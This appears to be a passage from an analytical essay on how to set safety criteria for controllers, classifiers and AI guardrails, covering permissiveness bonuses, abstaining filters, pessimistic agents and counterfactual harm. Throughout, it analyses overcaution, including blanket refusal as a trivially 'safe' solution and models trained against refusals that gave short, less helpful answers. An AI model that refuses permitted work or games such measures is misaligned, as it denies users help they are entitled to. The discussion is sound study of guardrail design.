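Ramadge and Wonham say that a largest solution may not exist when a model includes communication delays or simultaneous events. *Discussion on Supervisory Control by Solving Automata Equation* (2009) gives an example of two supervisors that are each valid with limited observation but whose union is not. Wonham and colleagues add that settling for any maximal solution helps a designer little, because the designer has no indication of where to look for one.

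One remedy is to require a stronger condition that unions do preserve. An early condition, normality, lets the supervisor disable only events that it can observe. The largest normal solution may be empty even when a useful supervisor exists. A newer condition, relative observability, removes the restriction to observable events and is generally more permissive. With either condition, the designer gets the largest solution that meets it, but a supervisor that doesn't meet it might allow more.

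The same problem can arise with a chatbot. Suppose two answers are harmless separately but together explain how to make a poison. A filter that sees the whole conversation can allow whichever answer is requested first and block the other. If the requests come from separate accounts, the filter's designers have to choose in advance which answer to block, and requiring the filter to be as permissive as possible doesn't determine which one.

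### A bonus, a floor or a ranking

A designer can reward permissiveness with a bonus, require a minimum level of it, or maximise it only among criteria that pass a safety test. Suppose a delivery robot can tip over on steep ground, and exactly 70% of its site is flat enough to be safe. A rule allows the robot onto the flattest share a of the site. Each patch added beyond a = 0.7 is steeper than the last, so let the total harm be (a − 0.7)² when a is above 0.7 and zero otherwise.

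With a bonus of w for each unit of ground allowed, training minimises

harm − wa.

Allowing more ground is worthwhile until the extra harm, 2(a − 0.7), equals w, so the best choice is a = 0.7 + w/2, capped at the whole site. With any positive bonus, the best choice therefore includes some dangerous ground. The table also shows the results if only 30% of the site is safe.

| Demand | Ground allowed if 70% is safe | Ground allowed if 30% is safe |
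|---|---|---|
| No harm, nothing else | anything from 0% to 70% | anything from 0% to 30% |
| Bonus of 0.1 | 75% | 35% |
| Bonus of 0.4 | 90% | 50% |
| No harm, floor of 50% | anything from 50% to 70% | impossible |
| No harm, then as much as possible | 70% | 30% |

At a bonus of 0.4, more than a fifth of the allowed ground is dangerous. The result depends on harm rising gradually from zero. If every dangerous patch carried the same fixed penalty instead, no dangerous ground would be allowed until the bonus exceeded that penalty, and then the whole site would be. Training penalties for barrier functions often rise gradually, because a state that only just breaks a condition adds almost nothing to the loss. This is one reason volume terms can produce unsafe certificates.

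A floor doesn't reward a rule for allowing more than the minimum, so with a floor of 50%, training may stop at 50% of the site although 70% is safe. If the floor is too high, no safe rule meets it. That failure can be useful, because the designer then learns that the floor conflicts with the safety requirement. But if training enforces the floor strictly and treats harm only as a penalty, it will return a rule that allows 50% of the site when only 30% is safe.

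Designers can also set a minimum probability of safety that a criterion must guarantee. *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions* (Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues, 2022) uses a function B to prove that a noisy system will stay safe for N steps with probability at least 1 − (η + βN), where η is the highest value B can have at the start and β is an upper limit on B's expected increase in each step. Setting B to 1 everywhere meets all the conditions, but η is then 1, so the guaranteed probability is only "at least zero". Requiring a guarantee of at least 95% would exclude this solution.

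The ranking gives the right answer in both columns, but it relies on a perfect safety test. Suppose a dangerous candidate has a 5% chance of passing the test. If a designer tests 20 such candidates independently, there is about a 64% chance that at least one passes. Choosing the most permissive candidate that passed then favours dangerous candidates, because they tend to allow more.

A ranking can also give safety too much priority. In the earlier threshold example, harmful and harmless requests had overlapping scores with no upper or lower limit, so only blanket refusal had a miss rate of exactly zero. If the safety test requires a rate of zero, blanket refusal is the only filter that passes, and maximising permissiveness has no effect unless the test is changed to tolerate some misses.

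### Two error limits and the option not to decide

Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson gave this problem its standard form in statistics. *The Rise of Null Hypothesis Significance Testing (NHST)* (2026) describes their result that, in many cases, one decision rule minimizes one type of error for a given rate of the other. Neyman–Pearson classification applies this idea to learned classifiers. For a safety filter, it means setting the highest acceptable miss rate and then blocking as few harmless requests as possible.

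If harmful requests have a mean score of 2, the filter must block 24% of harmless requests to achieve a miss rate of 10%, and 63% to achieve a miss rate of 1%. No threshold on these scores keeps both the miss rate and the share of harmless requests blocked below 10%.

The demand becomes feasible if the filter may leave some requests undecided, for example by passing them to a person. But this allows another empty solution, because a filter that decides almost nothing makes almost no errors. Researchers therefore measure coverage, the share of cases that a classifier decides. SelectiveNet, a neural network that Geifman and El-Yaniv introduced in 2019, jointly learns how to classify and when to abstain. Its loss averages the errors over the cases it decides and adds a squared penalty, rather than a hard limit, if coverage falls below a chosen target.

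The error rate over all decided cases can be low even when the rate among harmful cases is high. Suppose a filter decides 980 harmless requests correctly and 20 harmful ones, of which it misses 10. Its overall error rate is 1%, but it misses half of the harmful requests. In *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, Rava and Gang (2026) therefore limit the error rate separately among the harmful and the harmless cases that the classifier decides. Theirs is a ranked objective because they minimise the share of undecided cases subject to both limits.

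Their rule has two thresholds. Applied to the filter, it would allow requests that score below the lower threshold, block those above the upper one and leave the rest undecided. They test many pairs of thresholds on labelled examples, using a statistic that rises with each correct decision and falls with each error. A pair passes if the statistic is high enough for both kinds of request. They then use the highest lower threshold and the lowest upper threshold among the pairs that passed.

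The combined rule also passes, by an argument similar to the union proof. A harmful request counts as an error only if it falls below the lower threshold, and as a correct decision only if it falls above the upper one. On harmful requests, the combined rule makes the same errors as the passing pair with the highest lower threshold and at least as many correct decisions, so its statistic is at least as high. The argument for harmless requests is the same with the thresholds reversed. If the two thresholds cross, a single threshold decides every case and still passes. The rules that passed therefore include a most permissive one.

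Rava and Gang also guard against choosing a pair that passes by chance. They prove that the statistics of all pairs whose error exceeds a limit stay below a single random process, and they calculate how often that process would reach the pass mark. The guarantee therefore covers all the pairs at once, however many they test.

One of their simulations has the same overlap as the filter example, with both error limits at 10%. In another, the two groups form neighbouring rings that don't overlap, so a perfect rule could decide every case. They adapted an earlier method, Learn then Test, in two ways.

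| Method | Undecided, overlapping groups | Undecided, separate rings |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible rule | 19.4% | 0% |
| Rava and Gang | 42.2% | 20.1% |
| Learn then Test, fixed order | 42.6% | 77.6% |
| Learn then Test, Holm correction | 69.2% | 99.9% |

The Holm correction makes each test stricter because there are many candidates. On the rings, with only 200 labelled examples for testing, the resulting rule hardly decided anything, so its guarantee was valid but almost empty.

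Even Rava and Gang's method leaves more than twice as many cases undecided as necessary in the overlapping example, partly because it has to prove safety from limited data. They accepted a 5% chance of exceeding either error limit, but their rules did so in at most 0.54% of runs in any setting. Another method, by Ndaoud and colleagues, left fewer cases undecided but exceeded a limit in 35% to 77% of runs.

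The guarantee still holds if harmful requests become more common, but not if the requests themselves change, for example because attackers find new wording. *Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift* (2025) studies the harder case in which both groups change between training and use.

### Tight rules from good examples

Engineers can also learn formulas in temporal logic, such as the printer's requirement, from recordings of a system that behaved well. Recordings of bad behaviour are often unavailable because making them could mean, for example, hitting a pedestrian. Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, point out that the simplest formula that fits only good examples is "true", a degenerate solution that is too permissive because every possible execution satisfies it.

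Asking for the strictest formula produces the opposite fault, a formula that lists the recordings and forbids everything else. Roy and colleagues therefore limit the formula's size so that it is too small to list the recordings. Among the formulas within that limit, they look for one that has no stricter alternative, meaning that no other formula within the limit allows only some of the executions it allows. Several formulas can qualify, because each may allow something that the others forbid, and the algorithm returns one of them. *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (Neider and Roy, 2025) compares twelve groups of methods for learning such formulas, and only two of the groups work from good examples alone.

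*TeLEx*, by Jha, Tiwari and colleagues, starts with a template for a rule and learns the numbers in it from recordings. In the paper's example, a car's speed must fall to α or less within six seconds of the car starting to turn. In the recording, the speed falls to 8. The usual score for how well a recording satisfies such a rule is its margin, here α − 8. This is 0 for α = 8, 2 for α = 10 and 992 for α = 1,000. Choosing α to maximise the margin therefore leads to a rule that no car could break.

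They replace it with a tightness score, which for a simple inequality with margin r is

θ(r) = 1/(r + e^(−βr)) − e^(−r).

With β = 10, the score is about 2.2 at a margin of 0.25, 0.36 at a margin of 2 and 0.001 at a margin of 992. The score is −0.7 at a margin of −0.1, where the recording breaks the rule. It therefore peaks just inside the boundary, and a larger β moves the peak closer to the boundary. The curve is smooth, so an optimiser can follow its slope. This made learning 30 to 100 times faster than with methods that don't use slopes.

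A tight rule accurately describes what the car did, but it may be a poor safety criterion. A rule with α = 8 forbids a driver from slowing only to 9, although the recording contains no evidence that 9 is dangerous. Requiring tightness prevents vacuous rules but favours over-conservative ones. Methods that look for minimal constraints in demonstrations favour rules that allow too much, and the recordings can't show which kind of rule is right.

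A teacher who knows the correct criterion can narrow down the remaining candidates by labeling executions that distinguish between them, as in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026). If the true limit on the car's speed lies between 8 and 40, five questions that each halve the range will locate it to within 1.

### Gaming the demand for permissiveness

All these demands depend on a measure of permissiveness, and training or a designer can raise it without making the criterion more useful. Suppose the delivery robot's customers all live on one street, which covers 5% of the site. A rule that allows 65% of the ground can exclude that street and still meet a 50% minimum. Measuring the weighted coverage described earlier would reveal the omission.

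A designer can also enlarge the safe set by assuming easier conditions. In an earlier example, an object 8 metres from a wall that could brake at 1 metre per second squared had a highest safe speed of 4 metres per second. If wind can push it towards the wall with half its braking strength, the limit falls to about 2.8, so leaving the wind out enlarges the safe set. The larger set is the largest safe set for the system the designer described, so comparing it with the theoretical maximum for that system won't reveal the problem. Comparing two certificates by size is therefore meaningful only if they assume the same disturbances and the same motors.

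Allowing more actions doesn't guarantee that any of them complete a task. A supervisor could let a robot circle a warehouse by many different routes without ever letting it reach a shelf. Ramadge and Wonham guard against this by marking some states as completed tasks and requiring that the system can always reach one. Locking the doors of the maze also meets this requirement, so a criterion must still be permissive as well. Language models had a similar problem when training that penalised refusals taught them to give short, less helpful answers.

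A classifier can meet a quota by accepting only easy cases. In the hardware shop's audit, cleaners sent 4% of the harmless requests. A classifier that blocked all of them could still meet a quota of allowing 95% of harmless requests by allowing all the rest. Per-class error limits like Rava and Gang's wouldn't prevent this, because the cleaners' requests are in the same class as the other harmless requests. The shop would need a separate quota for cleaners.

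Separate floors require more data. If a test contains only 20 harmless requests from cleaners and the classifier allows all of them, its actual false-block rate for cleaners could still be as high as about 14%. Each extra floor also makes it more likely that no classifier can meet them all. If the cleaners' questions look too much like a poisoner's, the shop will have to improve the classifier, send the doubtful questions to a person, or accept more misses.

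## When heavy caution is justified

The hardware shop could also keep blocking the cleaners, though that would be hard to defend for a shop. In the threshold example, however, blocking 90% of harmless requests was the best choice once misses were harmful enough, so a high false-block rate doesn't prove that a criterion is defective. People who defend very strict criteria usually argue that the harm would be irreversible, that nobody can list all the hazards, or that the system can't tell dangerous cases from safe ones.

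### The case for caution

Most learning programs find out what works by trying things, which is acceptable only if they can recover from their mistakes. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) points out that a self-driving car can't make up for a crash by driving superbly later. In another of the paper's examples, an agent has two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can't learn which is which without trying one, and it may not get a second try.

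Unknown hazards are a separate problem. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) starts from the fact that designers can't list every bad outcome in a complex environment, so they can't rely on programming a system to avoid everything on a list.

Some false blocks are unavoidable even with a complete and precise rule. For example, a rule might forbid a chatbot from ever writing a program that would eventually delete a file, but no algorithm can determine for every program whether it would. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that for such rules, a guard that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permissible ones. If it wrongly blocked only a finite number, adding those outputs to a list of exceptions would make the guard decide every case correctly, which is impossible. But infinitely many outputs can still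 be a tiny share of what people ask for, and the paper states that its result doesn't show how often errors occur in practice.

### An agent that plans for its worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter designed an idealised agent that is cautious about anything new. It has many world-models that predict the results of its actions, and it updates its degree of belief in each model as it observes more. Suppose it runs a water-treatment plant and can keep the familiar schedule or try a new one. The table shows the long-run reward each model predicts, on a scale from 0 to 1.

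| World-model | Agent's belief | Familiar schedule | New schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| B | 7% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| C | 3% | 0.5 | 0 (ruins the pipes) |

An agent that averages over the models chooses the new schedule, which scores 0.87 against 0.60. The pessimistic agent instead proceeds as follows.

1. It takes the most probable models, in order, until they cover more than a share β of its belief.
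2. It scores each plan by the worst prediction that any of these models makes for it.
3. It picks the plan with the best such score, which is called the pessimistic value.

With β = 0.95, the agent considers only A and B, and chooses the new schedule. With β = 0.98, it also considers C, which lowers the new schedule's pessimistic value to 0. The familiar schedule's is 0.5, so the agent keeps it.

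An agent this cautious might never learn that the new schedule is safe, so it also has a mentor, such as a human operator, who can choose an action for it. At each step, the agent randomly draws a world-model according to its beliefs, along with a guess about how the mentor behaves, and calculates how well the mentor would do in that world. If the result exceeds the pessimistic value plus a random positive amount, the agent defers to the mentor. Suppose it draws model A and guesses that the operator would use the new schedule, for a value of 0.9, which is 0.4 above the pessimistic value. If the random amount is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2, the agent defers with probability 0.4/2, or 20%. It also defers whenever its pessimistic value is zero, because every plan might then be disastrous.

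The main safety theorem covers any event E that has never happened, within certain limits on how hard E is to compute. Consider a model that matches the true world exactly until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until E happens, no observation can distinguish this model from the truth, so the agent can't rule it out. If β is high enough, this model is always among those the agent considers. Every plan that leads directly to E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses something else or defers. The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause E is at most

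(1 − β)/w,

where w is its initial belief in that model. If w is 0.0001, a 99% guarantee requires β = 0.999999.

The designers don't need to describe E or even think of it. But the proof doesn't depend on E being bad, so the agent is just as reluctant to be the first to cause something harmless or very good. The mentor keeps the agent from being permanently over-conservative. If the operator tries the new schedule and the pipes survive, the agent can discard model C and use the schedule too.

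Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and that the probability of deferring falls to zero. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose heads or tails, although heads earns twice the reward, and the agent does better by learning to choose heads more than half the time. The results give no estimate of how long the learning takes, and they assume that the true world is among the agent's models. Nobody could run the agent in a realistic setting, because it would have to consider too many models.

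Plaut and colleagues study an agent that asks a mentor for help when its situation is unlike any it has seen, and that assumes similar situations call for similar actions. They prove that its average shortfall compared with the mentor and its rate of asking for help both approach zero over time. However, if n numbers describe a situation, their worst-case bound on the average shortfall shrinks only as T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps. Cutting the bound to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many steps when n is 1, and 10²² times as many when n is 10.

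*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) replaces the mentor with the option to abstain in unfamiliar situations. Its guarantee is also most meaningful when a situation can be described by a few numbers, and it requires that the agent be able to abstain, which is impossible for a plane in flight.

### Blocking actions by a cautious bound on harm

A guardrail can apply similar caution to another system's actions. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare the problem to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory of the world. Averaging the members' risk estimates could dilute the correct one. Using the highest estimate would be safe, but any far-fetched theory could then block an action. The paper therefore proposes using the highest estimate among members whose theories are still plausible.

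Suppose three theories predict different chances that an action causes harm, and the guardrail blocks anything above 10%.

| Theory | Belief | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1% |
| B | 8% | 5% |
| C | 2% | 90% |

The average is 3.1%, so a guardrail that averages would allow the action. The cautious guardrail keeps a theory only if the theory's probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all more probable ones. With α = 0.05, it keeps A and B, so it estimates the risk at 5% and allows the action. With α = 0.01, it also keeps C, so it estimates the risk at 90% and blocks the action.

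This estimate is at least as high as the true risk at every step, with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that α is less than δ times the initial belief in the true theory. (A simpler version picks the theory with the largest product of belief and predicted harm, which here is C. It needs independent observations from an unchanging source, and it works only after some unknown amount of data.)

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers. Each lever had an average payout that the agent had to learn, and the machine exploded if any single payout was too high, so the most rewarding levers were also the most dangerous. An episode lasted up to 25 pulls and ended early if the machine exploded or the guardrail rejected every lever. They ran 10,000 episodes for each risk limit.

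With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost all actions, so the agent rarely died and earned little. This happened even when the guardrail tolerated more risk per pull, because its estimates were usually well above the true risk. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. With α in between, it did about as well as the averaging guardrail, sometimes with fewer deaths and more reward, and sometimes the reverse. The experiment gives little reason to prefer the cautious bound to averaging.

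The guarantee also applies only where the guardrail is strictest. The machine had 1,024 possible hidden settings, all equally likely at the start, so a 95% guarantee requires α below about 0.00005. Above about 0.001 there is no guarantee. The intermediate values of α that let the agent earn something are far outside the range the theorem covers.

Many agents died even under a guardrail that knew the true theory when it allowed a 10% risk of death per pull. Bengio and colleagues calculate that 25 pulls at that risk would kill the agent about 93% of the time. Keeping the total risk over those pulls below 1% would require a limit of about 0.04% per pull. A limit that looks too strict for one action can therefore be reasonable for a system that acts thousands of times.

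The paper lists overcaution as an open problem. Some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict that harmless actions are harmful. The researchers suggest that a mentor could help by demonstrating safe behaviour. The bound also fails if the true theory isn't among those the guardrail considers. According to the forum commentary *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, addressing this limitation is the main mathematical work still to do.

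Bengio's group has since developed this idea into a proposal called Scientist AI, a system that predicts but has no goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests using it as a guardrail for other AI systems. In the latest version, described in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), the system withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), by at least a set amount compared with withholding it.

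This rule is stricter about rare harms than likely ones. With a limit of 0.5, it blocks an answer that raises the chance of harm from 0.1% to 0.2%, because the log-odds rise by 0.69, but allows one that raises it from 50% to 60%, because the log-odds rise by only 0.41. A designer who cares about the number of people harmed might want the opposite.

The rule also uses never answering as its baseline for safety. A predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it adds too much risk over that baseline, so one that never answers can't count as dangerous. The paper acknowledges that this assumes withholding an answer is the conservative option, and that cases where abstaining carries risk need a separate analysis. Statistical certificates can have a similar gap. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) notes that a standard way of calibrating guardrails for AI agents gives a valid certificate, but that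 the guardrail may meet it by blocking everything.

### A robot that stops in a moving crowd

A system can be cautious at every step and still do badly. One example is the freezing robot problem in crowd navigation, which Trautman and Krause (2010) describe in *Unfreezing the Robot*. Once the surroundings are complicated enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres.

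Suppose a robot in a corridor six metres wide predicts where three approaching people will be. Its predictions are less certain further ahead, so after a few seconds each person might be anywhere in a strip two metres wide. Together, the three strips can cover the whole corridor, although the people will fill only a small part of it.

Trautman and Krause argue that the problem has little to do with how accurately the robot predicts each person's path or how uncertain those predictions are. When people are walking close together, their current paths may leave no gap wide enough for the robot, even if it predicts them perfectly. People get through such crowds because others make room for them. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) attributes part of the problem to growing uncertainty, but agrees that perfect predictions wouldn't solve it without a model of how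 the robot and the people cooperate.

The frozen robot is therefore too cautious because its model of the world is wrong, and changing the threshold cannot correct that. A looser threshold would make the robot drive at people without improving its predictions of whether they will move. The fault can also appear well before the robot stops completely. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) cites an experiment in which performance was three times worse at densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre, whereas robots in another study did not freeze until the density reached 0.55. The paper counts a self-driving car that creeps across a junction as an example of the same problem.

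### What overblocking does to users and defenders

People also respond to a strict criterion by avoiding it. Suppose a hospital's chatbot has a filter meant to stop staff from accidentally sharing patients' records. A moderate filter misses 10% of these leaks. A strict filter misses only 1%, but it blocks so much ordinary work that 30% of the staff switch to personal accounts with no filter. If leaks are spread evenly across staff, about 31% now get through, and the strict filter does worse than the moderate one once more than about 9% of staff switch.

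A test on recorded requests would miss this, because the recordings don't change when staff leave. Ray similarly argues that when blocking changes what an AI agent tries next, tests on fixed records may not show the real tradeoff between misses and false blocks.

Overblocking can also take tools away from defenders. After Anthropic tightened the Fable 5 safeguards, a programmer who used only Fable 5 lost some help with fixing flaws, while an attacker could still find the same flaws with a weaker model.

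*Claude's constitution* is Anthropic's general statement of how it wants Claude to behave, separate from the lists of rules behind its classifiers. Anthropic writes there that "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe'" and that the risks of overcaution are as real as those of harm. It asks Claude to weigh possible harms against benefits, including educational, creative, economic and emotional ones.

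The document also counts benefits to Anthropic, which earns money when people find Claude useful, so it is better evidence of company policy than of how much harm overcaution does. It does not reject firm rules altogether, and says that they are more predictable than case-by-case judgement and make a model harder to manipulate. A company can consistently hold that refusals do harm and still accept that harm where failing to refuse could help somebody build a weapon.

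### Harm compared with what?

Whether silence can be harmful depends partly on the definition of harm. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) defines harm by comparing what happened to a person with what would have happened if the agent had taken a default action. Suppose a patient asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe to take together, and we score the patient's outcome from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

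| Chatbot's response | Outcome for the patient | Harm if the default is silence | Harm if the default is an accurate answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate answer | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Silence | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Wrong answer | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

If harm is measured against a default of silence, withholding help never counts as harm, so a chatbot that refuses everything has a perfect safety record whatever happens to its users. A designer who adopts this definition of harm makes blanket refusal an optimal solution before training begins.

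In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) use a default level of wellbeing instead of a default action. Roughly, an action harms someone if it causes an outcome that is below the default level and worse for them than an alternative outcome. Silence does no harm if the patient's default is 0.5, but it does if the default is 0.8, perhaps because patients can normally ask a pharmacist. Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict depends heavily on the choice of default, and generally expect the default to vary with the context.

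Counting every failure to help as harm would go too far. Richens and colleagues give the example of Alice, who decides not to give Bob her golf clubs. Bob would be better off with the clubs, but most people would say she failed to benefit him rather than harmed him. They argue that such cases can wrongly count as harm under the definition used by Beckers and colleagues.

The two approaches also differ when the bad outcome would have happened anyway. In another of Richens and colleagues' examples, an officer leaves a soldier to drown, and a gunman shoots the soldier. If the officer had attempted a rescue, a different gunman would have killed the soldier. By their definition the officer did no harm, because the soldier dies either way. This seems reasonable for the officer, but it creates a problem when two AI companies would each give a poisoner the same instructions, because each can say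 that its own answer made no difference.

I would not expect a single default to suit every system.

Silence may be a fair default for a chatbot that patients use out of curiosity, but not for one that has replaced a clinic's telephone line. In the same way, a lifeguard who ignores a drowning swimmer has done something worse than a passer-by who can't swim, because the swimmers were relying on the lifeguard. The designer has to choose the default based on what people would have without the system and what it has led them to expect.

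### Testing whether the caution is justified

If a criterion is strict for a good reason, loosening it should lead to more real harm, not just more violations of the criterion itself. Most of the strictness of Anthropic's first classifiers failed this test, because their replacements refused far less and still let fewer recorded attacks through.

When the harm is irreversible, nobody should test a block by lifting it to see what happens. It would take about three million newly allowed requests without a disaster to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in a million leads to one, and the test itself could cause a disaster. Experts can instead review blocked requests without answering them. If they find nothing harmful in a random sample of 3,000, probably no more than about 0.1% of the blocked requests are harmful. Whether that justifies the blocks still depends on how much harm such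 a request could do if it were allowed.

This test can mislead in cases like the frozen robot. Loosening the robot's threshold might well cause collisions, which would make its caution look justified. But a robot whose model accounted for how people make room could be both safer and faster. An auditor should therefore also ask whether better information or a better model would remove the need for the caution.

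**Does the criterion relax as evidence arrives?** A cautious criterion needs a safe source of evidence about the actions it blocks, such as supervised trials, simulations or expert review. Suppose a guardrail assigns 10% probability to the theory that an action causes harm one time in five, and 90% to the theory that it is harmless. With α = 0.05 and a 10% limit on risk, the guardrail blocks the action. If a mentor then performs it four times without harm, the probability of the dangerous theory falls to about 4.4%, which is below α, so the guardrail drops that theory and allows the action. If nobody ever performs the action and no other evidence arrives, the probability stays at 10% and the guardrail blocks the action forever.

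The people responsible for a criterion should be able to say in advance what evidence would lead them to loosen it. Blanket refusal fails this test because it treats every request the same, whatever anyone learns. A strict rule about engineered viruses could pass if its designers had agreed to narrow it once a classifier could reliably distinguish vaccine research from weapons work.

Heavy caution is easier to justify when blocked cases have another route. The pessimistic agent can be so cautious because its mentor can act when it won't. A company can provide something similar by passing doubtful requests to a person, giving vetted researchers fuller access or falling back to a weaker model. If such a route reduces the harm from a false block to a tenth, the company can justify ten times as many false blocks for each miss it prevents.

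The appeal route has to work in practice. If a classifier wrongly blocks 3,800 requests a day, everyone appeals and one reviewer can handle 100 appeals a day, the company needs 38 reviewers for the false blocks alone. With only two reviewers, most of the people it wrongly blocks will never get an answer.
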